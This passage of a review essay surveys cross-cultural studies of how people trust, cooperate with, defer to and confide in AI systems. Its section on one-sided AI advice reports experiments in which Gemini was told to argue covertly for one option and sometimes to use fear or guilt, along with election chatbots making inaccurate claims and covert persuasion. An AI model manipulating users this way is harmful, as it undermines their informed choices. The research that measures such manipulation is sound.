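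Other research has had mixed results. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) found that staff at a Japanese university had much more experience with robots than staff at an American one. But on tests of implicit attitudes, which measure people's associations indirectly, both groups associated humans with pleasant things more than they did robots. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* found that Japanese participants were more positive about robots than Dutch participants when asked directly, but implicit tests showed no difference.

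Japanese people may be more tolerant than Americans of machines that look human. Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, showed people pictures of robots and asked them to rate how comfortable they would feel with each, from 0 to 10. Americans' ratings fell from 7.20 for Kuri, a simple home robot, to 4.87 for Nadine, which has humanlike skin and hair, while Japanese ratings fell only from 6.22 to 5.47. The Japanese participants weren't more comfortable with robots in general, since they rated Kuri lower than the Americans did.

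These results make the negative estimates for humanlike chatbots in Japan harder to explain. If Japanese people mind humanlike machines less than Americans do, a chatbot with a human name and emoji shouldn't put them off more. However, looking at a picture of a robot is very different from having a text conversation, and a name and emoji are much less humanlike than artificial skin.

According to Folk, Wu and Heine's abstract in Lewis's *Cultural Beings* (2025), a research roundup, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to a human, more than students with a European background did. A second study found similar differences between adults in China and Japan and adults in the United States, which the researchers attributed to a greater tendency in East Asia to anthropomorphize technology. But participants only imagined these conversations, according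 to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. The Japanese participants who actually talked to GPT-4o were no more inclined than people in most other countries to see it as human.

### Fair play in Japan and the United States

The best-known behavioral evidence about Japan comes from *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 600 people recruited in Japan in 2021 with 604 Americans from an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). Each person played one game for money, either with another person or with an AI.

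Their trust game was simpler than the one with the chatbots. The first player could end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then share, which gave each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose at the same time. Each could earn more by defecting, but both did worse if both defected than if both cooperated.

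| | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player takes the risk | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player shares | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference is in the second row. When their partner had already taken a risk on them, Americans shared with an AI less than half as often as with a person. Japanese participants also shared somewhat less often with the AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person.

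The paper's claim that exploitation of cooperative machines is "absent in Japan" is too strong. Across the two games combined, 61 percent of Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 69 percent with people. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The evidence that Japanese people exploit machines less than Americans do is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries wasn't statistically significant.

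The gap between human and AI partners also varies in other studies. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, participants cooperated with humans 52 percent of the time and with AI 49 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI in the Japanese and American games was also very different from an assistant. It didn't talk to anyone, and it made each choice at random, cooperating as often as human players had. The researchers told participants that it was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. No person benefited from the points it earned.

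### Treating a machine fairly and accepting its authority

VIVE's *Why the Japanese Trust AI More* (2025), a company blog post about this experiment, draws the wrong conclusion in its title. Only the first player's choice involves trust, because that player is vulnerable and doesn't know what the partner will do. On that choice, Japan and the United States were nearly identical, at 79 and 78 percent. The second player already knows that the AI has cooperated and has nothing to fear from it, so sharing the points is a matter of fairness.

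A second player has power over the machine and decides whether to use that power selfishly, whereas someone who defers accepts the machine's judgment. The woman with the fever might thank her assistant, feel bad about snapping at it and still take 400 mg instead of the 600 mg it recommended. People also accept a calculator's answer without feeling they owe it anything.

Fairness towards machines may still matter where people and machines compete for something, such as space on the road. In *Philosophy*, a press release from LMU Munich, lead author Jurgis Karpus suggests that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York, because people in Japan would be less inclined to cut in front of them. Neither game tested whether passengers would trust such a taxi to drive safely.

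Neither the chatbot experiments nor the cooperation games tested whether Japanese users change their minds on an AI's advice more readily than Americans do.

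## One-sided AI advice in the United States, the United Kingdom and India

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which a chatbot argued for one side of a question, so the researchers could see directly who gave up their first opinion. The experiments involved 10,101 crowd workers and covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the chatbot was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. India's results differed from those of the other two countries on most measures, but that doesn't necessarily mean that Indians were easier or harder for the AI to influence.

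### From a first opinion to a payment

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

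About two-thirds of participants then discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini was instructed to argue for one option without revealing that aim. With half of these participants, it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as playing on fear or guilt. With the other half, it was instructed not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The remaining third of participants instead read a set of cards that favored one option. Nobody got balanced information, so the experiments measure the effect of a one-sided conversation compared with one-sided reading.

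Everyone then gave a second rating. A belief "flipped" if a person who had disagreed with the AI or the cards crossed the midpoint to agree with them. It was "strengthened" if a person who had agreed or been neutral moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Next, participants could make a free commitment, either to sign a petition or to talk to a financial or health adviser. Finally, they could give up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or try their chosen supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

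Flipping a belief is close to deference, since the person abandons a position after the AI argues against it. None of the measures captures overreliance, because the policy questions have no agreed right answer and the products didn't exist.

### What the conversation added

The table shows some of the results for the three countries combined.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
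|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI was much more persuasive than the cards in finance, moderately more persuasive in policy and hardly more persuasive in health. The health cards may have been unusually effective because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. In the policy experiments, Gemini used a manipulative technique in 30 percent of its replies when it was instructed to and in 9 percent when it wasn't, but it was about equally persuasive either way.

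### How the three countries differed

Akbulut and colleagues compared how often each outcome occurred in the three countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. According to the paper's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant, but the detailed results list only 12 such comparisons, 7 of them not significant.

With samples this large, a tiny p-value can accompany a modest difference, so the size of the gaps matters more. It is possible to work backwards to them. A test of the difference between two countries' rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, uses this statistic:

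$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is the rate in both countries combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each. Each reported p-value corresponds to a value of $z$. These values, the totals for all three countries and the direction of the difference give the approximate rates below. The rates for strengthened beliefs are rougher, because they assume that the same share of people in each country started out neutral or in agreement.

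| | UK | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 52% | 62% | 41% |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 62% | 60% | 40% |
| Health: wanted an adviser | 15% | 16% | 36% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 4% | 7% | 23% |

Indian participants were more willing to act, although their beliefs strengthened less often. Both can be true because someone can sign a petition without becoming more certain about the policy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier research in which effects on attitudes and behavior did not always correspond.

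The paper's discussion of finance doesn't specify whether India's figures were higher or lower than the other countries'. The totals imply that either about 39 percent of Indian participants asked for a financial adviser or fewer than 2 percent did. The higher figure is far more plausible, given how many wanted a health adviser. In the other countries, 11 or 12 percent asked for a financial adviser. The gaps were also large for strengthened beliefs (about 30 points) and for investing the bonus (about 20 points), but p-values can't show which country had the higher figure.

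India differed least from the other two countries on flipped beliefs, the measure closest to deference. Two comparisons involving India were not statistically significant, and both were with the UK on flips, one in policy and one in finance. Estimated the same way, the gap in flips between India and either of the other countries was at most about nine points.

### A difference in outcomes or in susceptibility?

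These comparisons pooled everyone in a country, including the people who read cards and never spoke to the AI. They therefore show a difference in outcomes, meaning that people in one country more often ended up signing, donating or buying. A difference in susceptibility would mean that the AI changed people's behavior more in one country than in another. To find one, researchers must first calculate the AI's effect within each country:

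$$\text{effect of the AI} = \text{rate after the chat} - \text{rate after the cards}$$

They can then compare these effects between countries. Suppose 22 percent of Indians buy a supplement after reading the cards and 24 percent after the chat, while in the UK the rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. Indians buy far more supplements, but the AI influences the British more, raising purchases by 3 percentage points rather than 2. Pooling the two conditions would show only that Indians buy more.

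The real health results suggest that something like this happened, at least in part. The gap between India and the UK in paying for supplements was about 19 points. Indians made up 26 percent of the health sample, so if the AI had raised their rate by 19 points and changed nothing elsewhere, the combined rate would have risen by about five points. But 10.5 percent of people paid after talking to the AI and 9.7 percent after reading the cards, a difference of less than one point, so most of the gap between the two countries must have had another cause.

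This doesn't establish that people in the three countries were equally susceptible. The AI had a much larger effect in finance, which could have varied a great deal between countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test for manipulation wherever they deploy a system, which is sensible while nobody knows how susceptibility differs between countries. But a law protecting groups especially vulnerable to manipulation would need evidence of susceptibility. The researchers aim to release their data, and anyone with access to it could compare the AI's effects by country.

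### Explanations other than culture

Even the difference in outcomes may have little to do with culture. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, describes changes in thought and behavior as varying by "topic, culture and context", but the experiments varied all three at once and did not measure cultural values.

The topics differed most in the policy experiments. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers. Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and facial recognition by the police, and the British considered taxes on private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Indians might sign a petition about wages more readily than Americans sign one about public broadcasting only because the issue matters more to them.

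The funds also differed. The safe Indian fund might gain 12 percent in a good year, compared with 8 percent for the British and American one, and might lose more in a bad year. The health experiments are a better comparison because the paper lists the same supplements for all three countries. India's lead in commitments was at least as large in those experiments, so different topics can't fully explain it.

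The bonuses also make the countries harder to compare. Participants could donate from a bonus of $3 in the US, £3 in the UK or ₹180 in India. At market exchange rates, ₹180 is worth about $2, though it buys more in India than $2 does in the United States. The measure counted anyone who gave up any part of the bonus, which in India could be as little as ₹18. A three-day trial of the supplements cost a fifth of the bonus, and whether that seemed a bargain would depend on local prices. But Indians were also more willing to see an adviser, which cost nothing.

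Response styles could also explain some of the difference. People who tend to agree would sign and donate more often, whether the argument came from an AI or a card, and people who avoid the ends of a scale would have fewer beliefs counted as strengthened. Together, these tendencies would produce the pattern seen in India.

The participants may also have differed in ways unrelated to nationality. Separate teams helped collect the data in India and in the other two countries, and crowd workers in India may differ from the general population more than British or American ones do. The Indian materials were in English, which excluded most Indians, and English was probably a second language for many who took part. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to the same arguments in Hindi or Tamil.

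Participants answered questions about their knowledge of AI and their attitudes to it and, in the relevant experiments, about their financial literacy or concern for their health. The country comparisons don't adjust for any of these factors. Adjusting for them would be an easy next step, but participants answered the questions after the persuasion attempt, which may have affected what they said about AI.

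### Persuasion in other countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring susceptibility. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Comparing the two groups within a country shows the chatbot's effect there, regardless of each candidate's initial popularity.

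Talking to a candidate's chatbot rather than the rival's raised the share of people who intended to vote for that candidate by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. The effect seems to have been larger in Canada than in the United States, since the intervals around the two countries' estimates don't overlap.

Broad theories of culture don't explain this well. The United States and Canada would both count as dignity cultures, yet the Canadian results were closer to the Polish ones. Many Americans may already have made up their minds about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The experiments also took place in different years. Science Media Centre Spain points out that the participants were volunteers and that the researchers didn't observe real votes.

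In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). How much persuasion depends on facts is less clear. In Canada, telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence cut the gain in support for the conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 to 2.5 points. In Poland, vote choice did not differ significantly between persuasion strategies, though the estimates were imprecise.

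An experiment with a more helpful chatbot shows why each country needs its own control group. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. People who used it were immediately better at spotting photographs with false captions than people who got no help, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but the advantage was gone a week later. The researchers found no reliable difference when they compared the countries directly, although the decline looked sharpest in India and Singapore.

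*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a British experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions about 2.9 percentage points further than a fixed message written by an AI. Repeating this comparison in several countries, on the same topics, would show whether conversation adds more to an AI's influence in some countries than in others.

Distrusting an AI may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that was introduced as either American or Chinese. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less but still adopted its arguments. The experiment varied the AI's supposed country rather than the user's, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would respond the same way.

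All these experiments steered people into a conversation about the topic, which may seldom happen in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday purposes. Eight weeks of covert persuasion on universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. How often users raise a subject with an assistant could therefore matter more than how easily it persuades them, and that frequency may also vary by country.

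## Moral and expert advice from AI across countries

The persuasion experiments used chatbots instructed to argue for one side, but people also seek advice from assistants on their own initiative, including moral advice. The woman with the fever, for example, might feel better by morning and ask whether it would be wrong to call in sick anyway. The answer can't be checked against a leaflet, so studies of moral advice, like studies of policy opinions, can measure deference but not overreliance.

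### Pushing a man off a footbridge

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The only way to save them is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Utilitarian advice is to push, because utilitarians judge an act only by its consequences and aim for the best total outcome, and one death is better than five. Deontological advice is not to push, because deontologists think that rights and duties also matter, and that killing is wrong even when it does more good than harm.

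People's answers depend on how the death comes about. In another version, pulling a switch sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. More people accept this death, which is a side effect, than the death on the footbridge, which is the means of saving the others.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice on two kinds of dilemma. Each saw either human or AI advisers, but everyone saw both utilitarian and deontological advice. Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

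People dislike utilitarian human advisers as well as utilitarian machines. Myers and Everett cite an earlier study in 22 countries as part of the evidence that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save several. Someone who refuses to kill on principle may seem more predictable, or more committed to the people around them.

### Advice in twelve countries

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens and colleagues, 2026) compared how 6,896 people in 12 countries responded to human and AI moral advisers. Participants generally trusted the human advisers more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers this study, adds that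 people changed their judgments by similar amounts whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

Deontological advice may have more influence because many people already partly agree with it. Someone who has reluctantly decided to push the man may be relieved to hear that it would be wrong. In a study for a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff asked people to make moral decisions, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and asked them to decide again. They were much less likely to keep their decision when the advice opposed it. In the sacrificial dilemmas, this was especially true of people who had first chosen the utilitarian option.

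Surprise may also be part of the reason. If people expect a machine to simply maximize the number of lives saved, one that advises against sacrificing some people to save more may seem more thoughtful than they had assumed. But people also prefer deontological advice from humans, so surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The average for 12 countries doesn't show that people were equally ready to follow AI in each of them. Comparing countries is also difficult because people start from different moral positions. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas and found that answers varied between countries even without advice from AI.

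Suppose that 80 percent of people in one country would refuse to push the man, compared with 50 percent in another. An AI then advises everyone not to push and persuades half of those in each country who would have pushed. Refusals rise by 10 percentage points in the first country and 25 in the second, so people in the second seem two and a half times as deferential. The switch fraction, which counts only people who initially disagreed with the AI, would be 50 percent in both countries.

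### Following an adviser one trusts less

People can trust an AI adviser less than a human one and still follow it just as much, partly because trusting humans more doesn't mean distrusting AI. Someone who rates a human adviser at six out of seven and an AI at five trusts both. Whether people trust humans more also depends on which humans researchers ask about. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, both Chinese and American participants trusted AI less than people close to them but more than people distant from them.

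In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) distinguish two ways advice can change a person's mind. If a friend tells you not to buy a certain bicycle and you drop the idea because you trust your friend, you are deferring. If your friend instead points out that it is a downhill mountain bike and your ride to work is flat and paved, you can see for yourself that it is a bad choice. You then change your mind because of the reasons, which you could do even if you didn't trust your friend at all. Advice can also work in both ways at once.

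The difference between giving in to an AI and being convinced by its argument matters for every measure of deference in this field. The switch fraction and the weight of advice measure movement towards the AI's answer, but they can't show which of the two caused it.

Earlier research on AI moral advice had used the trolley problem and fixed, pre-written answers. Landes and colleagues chose everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, on the grounds that people are far more likely to ask an assistant about these. They ran three studies:

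| | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Whether advice written by a language model was described as coming from the model or from a human philosopher | People rated the human as more trustworthy, but both were equally persuasive |
| Study 2 | Whether a real language model had earlier given good advice or inappropriate, rambling advice | The model's record made no difference to how persuasive it was, nor did how trustworthy people judged it |
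| Study 3 | Whether the model backed its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones | Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive |

In Studies 2 and 3, participants interacted with a real model, but the researchers controlled the advice about the dilemmas that appeared to come from it. In Study 2, for example, everyone saw advice from Study 1 as if the model had just written it. Any difference in persuasion could therefore come only from what people thought of the model.

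The first two studies seem to be evidence against deference, because people deferring to an authority should have followed the more trusted adviser, or the one with the better record, more closely. The third study suggests that people do defer, since they followed a recommendation without reasons as readily as one with good reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result in its title. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one response at a time. People seem to take advice that looks good enough and resist it when it looks absurd, without thinking much about who or what gave it.

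The third study can also be read another way: people who saw a bare recommendation may have supplied the reasons themselves, which would be closer to reflection than deference. People already know the arguments for and against taking the last slice of pizza, so a chatbot that spells them out adds little. The woman with the fever couldn't supply the reasons for "take 600 mg", because she doesn't know how the drug works. Reasons might therefore matter more in medicine or law than in everyday ethics.

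Comments from a military exercise suggest that some people have their own reasons for accepting or rejecting a robot's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making, participants received advice from a robot or a human. One person advised by the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in that group described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. However, people may not know what influenced them, and few would admit to obeying a robot.

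Low stakes could also weaken the link between trust and behavior. Changing an answer about an imaginary dilemma has no real consequences, and Everett and colleagues note that risk affects whether people act on their attitudes. They also cite evidence that some people find an AI more persuasive when its advice is selfish, and someone who wants permission to be selfish can follow such advice without trusting the AI.

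Some evidence suggests that the source does matter. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each, and said how much they agreed. They agreed less with judgments they believed were an AI's, regardless of who had written them. But some participants may have guessed that an argument came from a machine because they disliked it. Landes and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by telling people where the advice came from.

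People can also rate AI's moral advice highly when they judge the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist and compared the columnist's answers with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57 percent preferred the AI's advice, a narrow majority in a group this small.

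### Human and AI experts in India and richer countries

Everyday ethics has few recognized experts, so the source of advice might matter more in fields where expertise is clearer. A comparison by Agrawal and colleagues (2023) examined trust in human and AI experts, responsibility for decisions, and reliance on advice. Its roughly 650 participants came from India and from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of the results.

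The Indian participants thought human experts were more capable than AI, whereas the OECD participants thought the reverse. This is unexpected because India ranks near the top of many polls on trust in AI. But most polls don't compare AI with human experts, and people who think well of AI may think even better of a human expert. A general tendency to agree with survey statements can't easily explain the result, since it should raise ratings of humans and AI alike.

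That tendency is a bigger problem for the findings on responsibility. Participants in both samples took a lot of responsibility for their own decisions. Those from OECD countries were fairly unwilling to hold an AI adviser, its programmer or its producer responsible as well, but Indian participants gave all three high ratings. The Indian participants may have a broader idea of who is responsible for a bad decision, or they may simply give higher ratings.

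One worry about AI advice is that it may let people feel less accountable. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. But the Indian participants held the AI and its makers responsible without taking noticeably less responsibility themselves, so the difference, if it is real, doesn't mean that Indians use AI to escape blame.

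Indian and OECD participants disagreed about whether humans or AI were more capable, but neither group had much of a preference between human and AI experts when choosing advice. A researcher who had measured only perceived capability would probably have predicted a large difference in behavior. How much participants relied on expert advice depended on the scenario, and in different ways in the two samples.

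Agrawal and colleagues published their results when people had much less experience with AI assistants. "OECD" is also too broad a category to support many conclusions about culture, because it includes the United States, Japan, Turkey and Mexico, which differ a great deal on Hofstede's dimensions.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), an even older experiment, found a similar lack of difference across three regions. It measured separately whether people changed their answer at all and how far they moved once they decided to change it, two steps that an average weight of advice combines. People received the same advice, labeled as coming from either humans or an AI. The label did not predict how far people moved in any of the three regions. Prior beliefs strongly affected whether people changed their answer but had little effect on how far they moved.

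This may help explain why studies can disagree about whether trust matters. If people's opinion of AI mainly affects whether they consider its advice, experiments in which everyone sees the advice and responds to it may miss much of that effect, because people who distrust AI may never ask it for advice in ordinary life.

People in different countries can also trust algorithms equally for different reasons. Everett and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Americans and Indians trusted algorithms about equally. Americans who worried that an algorithm would overlook what made them unique trusted it less, while among Indians, familiarity with the algorithm mattered more. A designer might therefore need to address different concerns in the two countries even if measured trust is the same.

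### Religion and the moral authority of chatbots

Differences within a country, such as those in religiosity, can be as relevant as differences between countries. Religious people may have less use for a chatbot's moral advice because they already have scripture, clergy and a congregation. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) examined how religiosity relates to seeking moral advice from AI in a series of studies. David DeSteno, who collaborated on the research, described the results in the *Washington Post*.

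*People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026) reports that more religious people were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority and asked them for moral guidance more often. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people seek moral advice in general.

DeSteno links the two findings by suggesting that religious people seek AI's guidance because they see it as an authority. That is plausible, but the association alone doesn't show which came first. Someone who gets sensible answers from a chatbot every week may gradually come to see it as an authority. DeSteno also says it remains unclear why believers are more inclined to treat AI as a source of moral wisdom.

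Asking for advice is also different from deferring to it. A believer might ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister, compare its answer with a pastor's and follow the pastor. If Landes and colleagues are right that people decide whether to accept each response separately, greater respect for AI might lead people to ask it more questions without making them more likely to accept any particular answer. The additional questions could still increase the AI's influence.

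IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) covers a study of nearly 1,800 members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It describes American members as increasingly open to discussing with AI their ethical dilemmas and personal worthiness, meaning whether they live up to the church's standards. Church leaders have cautioned against treating the technology as religious guidance.

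The link between religion and attitudes to machines may vary by country. In *Religiosity differently influences moral attitude for robots in the US and Japan*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues studied 3,781 people across the two countries. They found that religiosity related differently in each country to moral care, or how far people think a robot deserves moral consideration. Moral care for a robot is different from taking its advice, but the result is still a reason to test the findings of Zheng et al. in Japan before applying them to Shinto or Buddhist believers there.

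### Does accepting hierarchy make people defer to AI?

Some researchers use power distance to explain why trust in AI differs between countries. Everett and colleagues describe a systematic review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries, in which average trust in AI ranged from about 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia on a scale from 0 to 100. The review attributes such differences to factors including power distance, uncertainty avoidance and experience with automation.

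The ranking only loosely matches power distance. Malaysia's place in it fits the theory, since the country has one of the highest scores on Hofstede's index. But people in the United States and Canada trusted AI more than people did in Spain and Japan, where power distance is higher. The ranking is also based on average stated trust, which did not reliably predict whose advice people followed in the 12-country study.

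Respect for hierarchy might also lead people to trust human authorities rather than AI. Indian society scores high on power distance, and Indian participants in Agrawal and colleagues' study thought human experts were more capable than AI. Similarly, a Latter-day Saint who respects church leaders has a reason to heed their warnings about AI.

Even people who see AI as an authority may not follow its advice more closely, if the findings of Landes and colleagues apply to them. But they didn't compare cultures, and describing the adviser as a philosopher, a professor or an AI might well matter more in a society where people pay closer attention to rank. Repeating the first of their studies in countries with high and low power distance would test this directly.

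Individual scores give the theory little more support. In the 2016 questionnaire study by Chien and colleagues, they reliably predicted trust only among the 120 Turkish students, and that correlation is compatible with true values from about 0.03 to 0.38. The study also measured trust rather than deference.

A better test would measure power distance in each participant, vary whether the adviser is a human or an AI, and record how far people move towards its advice:

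$$\text{shift} = a + b_1 \cdot \text{AI} + b_2 \cdot \text{PD} + b_3 \cdot (\text{AI} \times \text{PD})$$

Here AI is 1 for an AI adviser and 0 for a human one, and PD is the participant's own acceptance of unequal power. If $b_2$ is positive, people who accept hierarchy follow human advisers more. If $b_3$ is also positive, the effect is stronger for AI. Without a human adviser for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether these people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general.

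Measuring individuals also makes far better use of a large sample. Across 12 countries, a correlation between national power distance and deference must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Among 6,896 individuals, a correlation of just over 0.02 would be enough, though one that small would matter little in practice.

Some researchers already measure each participant's cultural outlook. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas, every participant first filled in a Russian version of a questionnaire on analytic and holistic thinking. The researchers used it, together with answers from a control group, to prepare responses that would mostly contradict participants' own moral views. Some participants then saw these responses presented as coming from other people, and others saw them presented as coming from an AI, with or without its reasoning.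 Adding a power distance questionnaire to this design would take little effort and would show whether people who accept hierarchy are the ones who defer to the AI.

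## Telling chatbots sensitive information in different countries

A woman with a fever can tell her assistant that she is pregnant and then ignore its advice, so experiments on advice can't show how readily people confide in chatbots. Researchers have studied this by asking people how worried they are about privacy, asking what they would be willing to tell a chatbot, and reading what they have typed. Most comparisons between countries measure worry about privacy, and few researchers have studied what people in different countries type.

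### Worry and willingness

Privacy worries are common in very different countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, found concern about AI and privacy alongside high hopes for AI in healthcare. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 84 percent of people in 16 countries are concerned about their online privacy, including nearly everyone in India, Kenya and South Africa. People can evidently worry about their data and still trust AI, since three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trust it, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

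A country can also seem more worried in general because its people object to a few kinds of data. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) surveyed Americans and Germans about augmented-reality devices that track eye movements. Germans were more concerned about most of the personal details such a device might reveal, but typical answers differed for only three: body mass index, gender and heart conditions. Americans were roughly neutral about these, while Germans were uncomfortable.

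Asking people what they would be willing to tell a chatbot comes closer to measuring what they actually do. *LLMs for health* (2026), for example, describes a health scenario and asks people how likely they would be to share information such as medical data with a chatbot. But people who only imagine a symptom have less to gain from the chatbot's answer than people who have it, so they may be less willing to share.

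What people tell a chatbot can also depend on its interface. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten American computing students did tasks such as drafting emails from material that contained sensitive details. They showed little concern for privacy until a panel highlighted those details before they sent a message. The same students worked with and without the panel, so a difference in disclosure between two countries could come from the apps people use there rather than from their culture.

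### What Americans tell ChatGPT

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82 percent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. But 47.0 percent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3 percent their finances and 12.7 percent legal matters. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private.

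The stark disconnect the researchers see between concern and behavior may be smaller than it looks. Someone who has told ChatGPT about her debts has good reason to call her conversations sensitive, while someone who only asks for recipes doesn't. People can also discuss health without revealing anything about themselves, for instance by asking how vaccines work.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a sample of real conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users had received free access to the models in return for sharing their data. An automatic detector found personal information, most often names, in over 70 percent of queries. Almost 15 percent mentioned sensitive topics that these detectors aren't built to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

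The 70 percent figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves, because many of the names came from stories they had asked the model to write. The sample is also unusual because WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. WildChat records each user's country, but Mireshghallah and colleagues analyzed only English conversations, so comparing Japan with the United States in these data would leave out everyone who wrote in Japanese.

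### Chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

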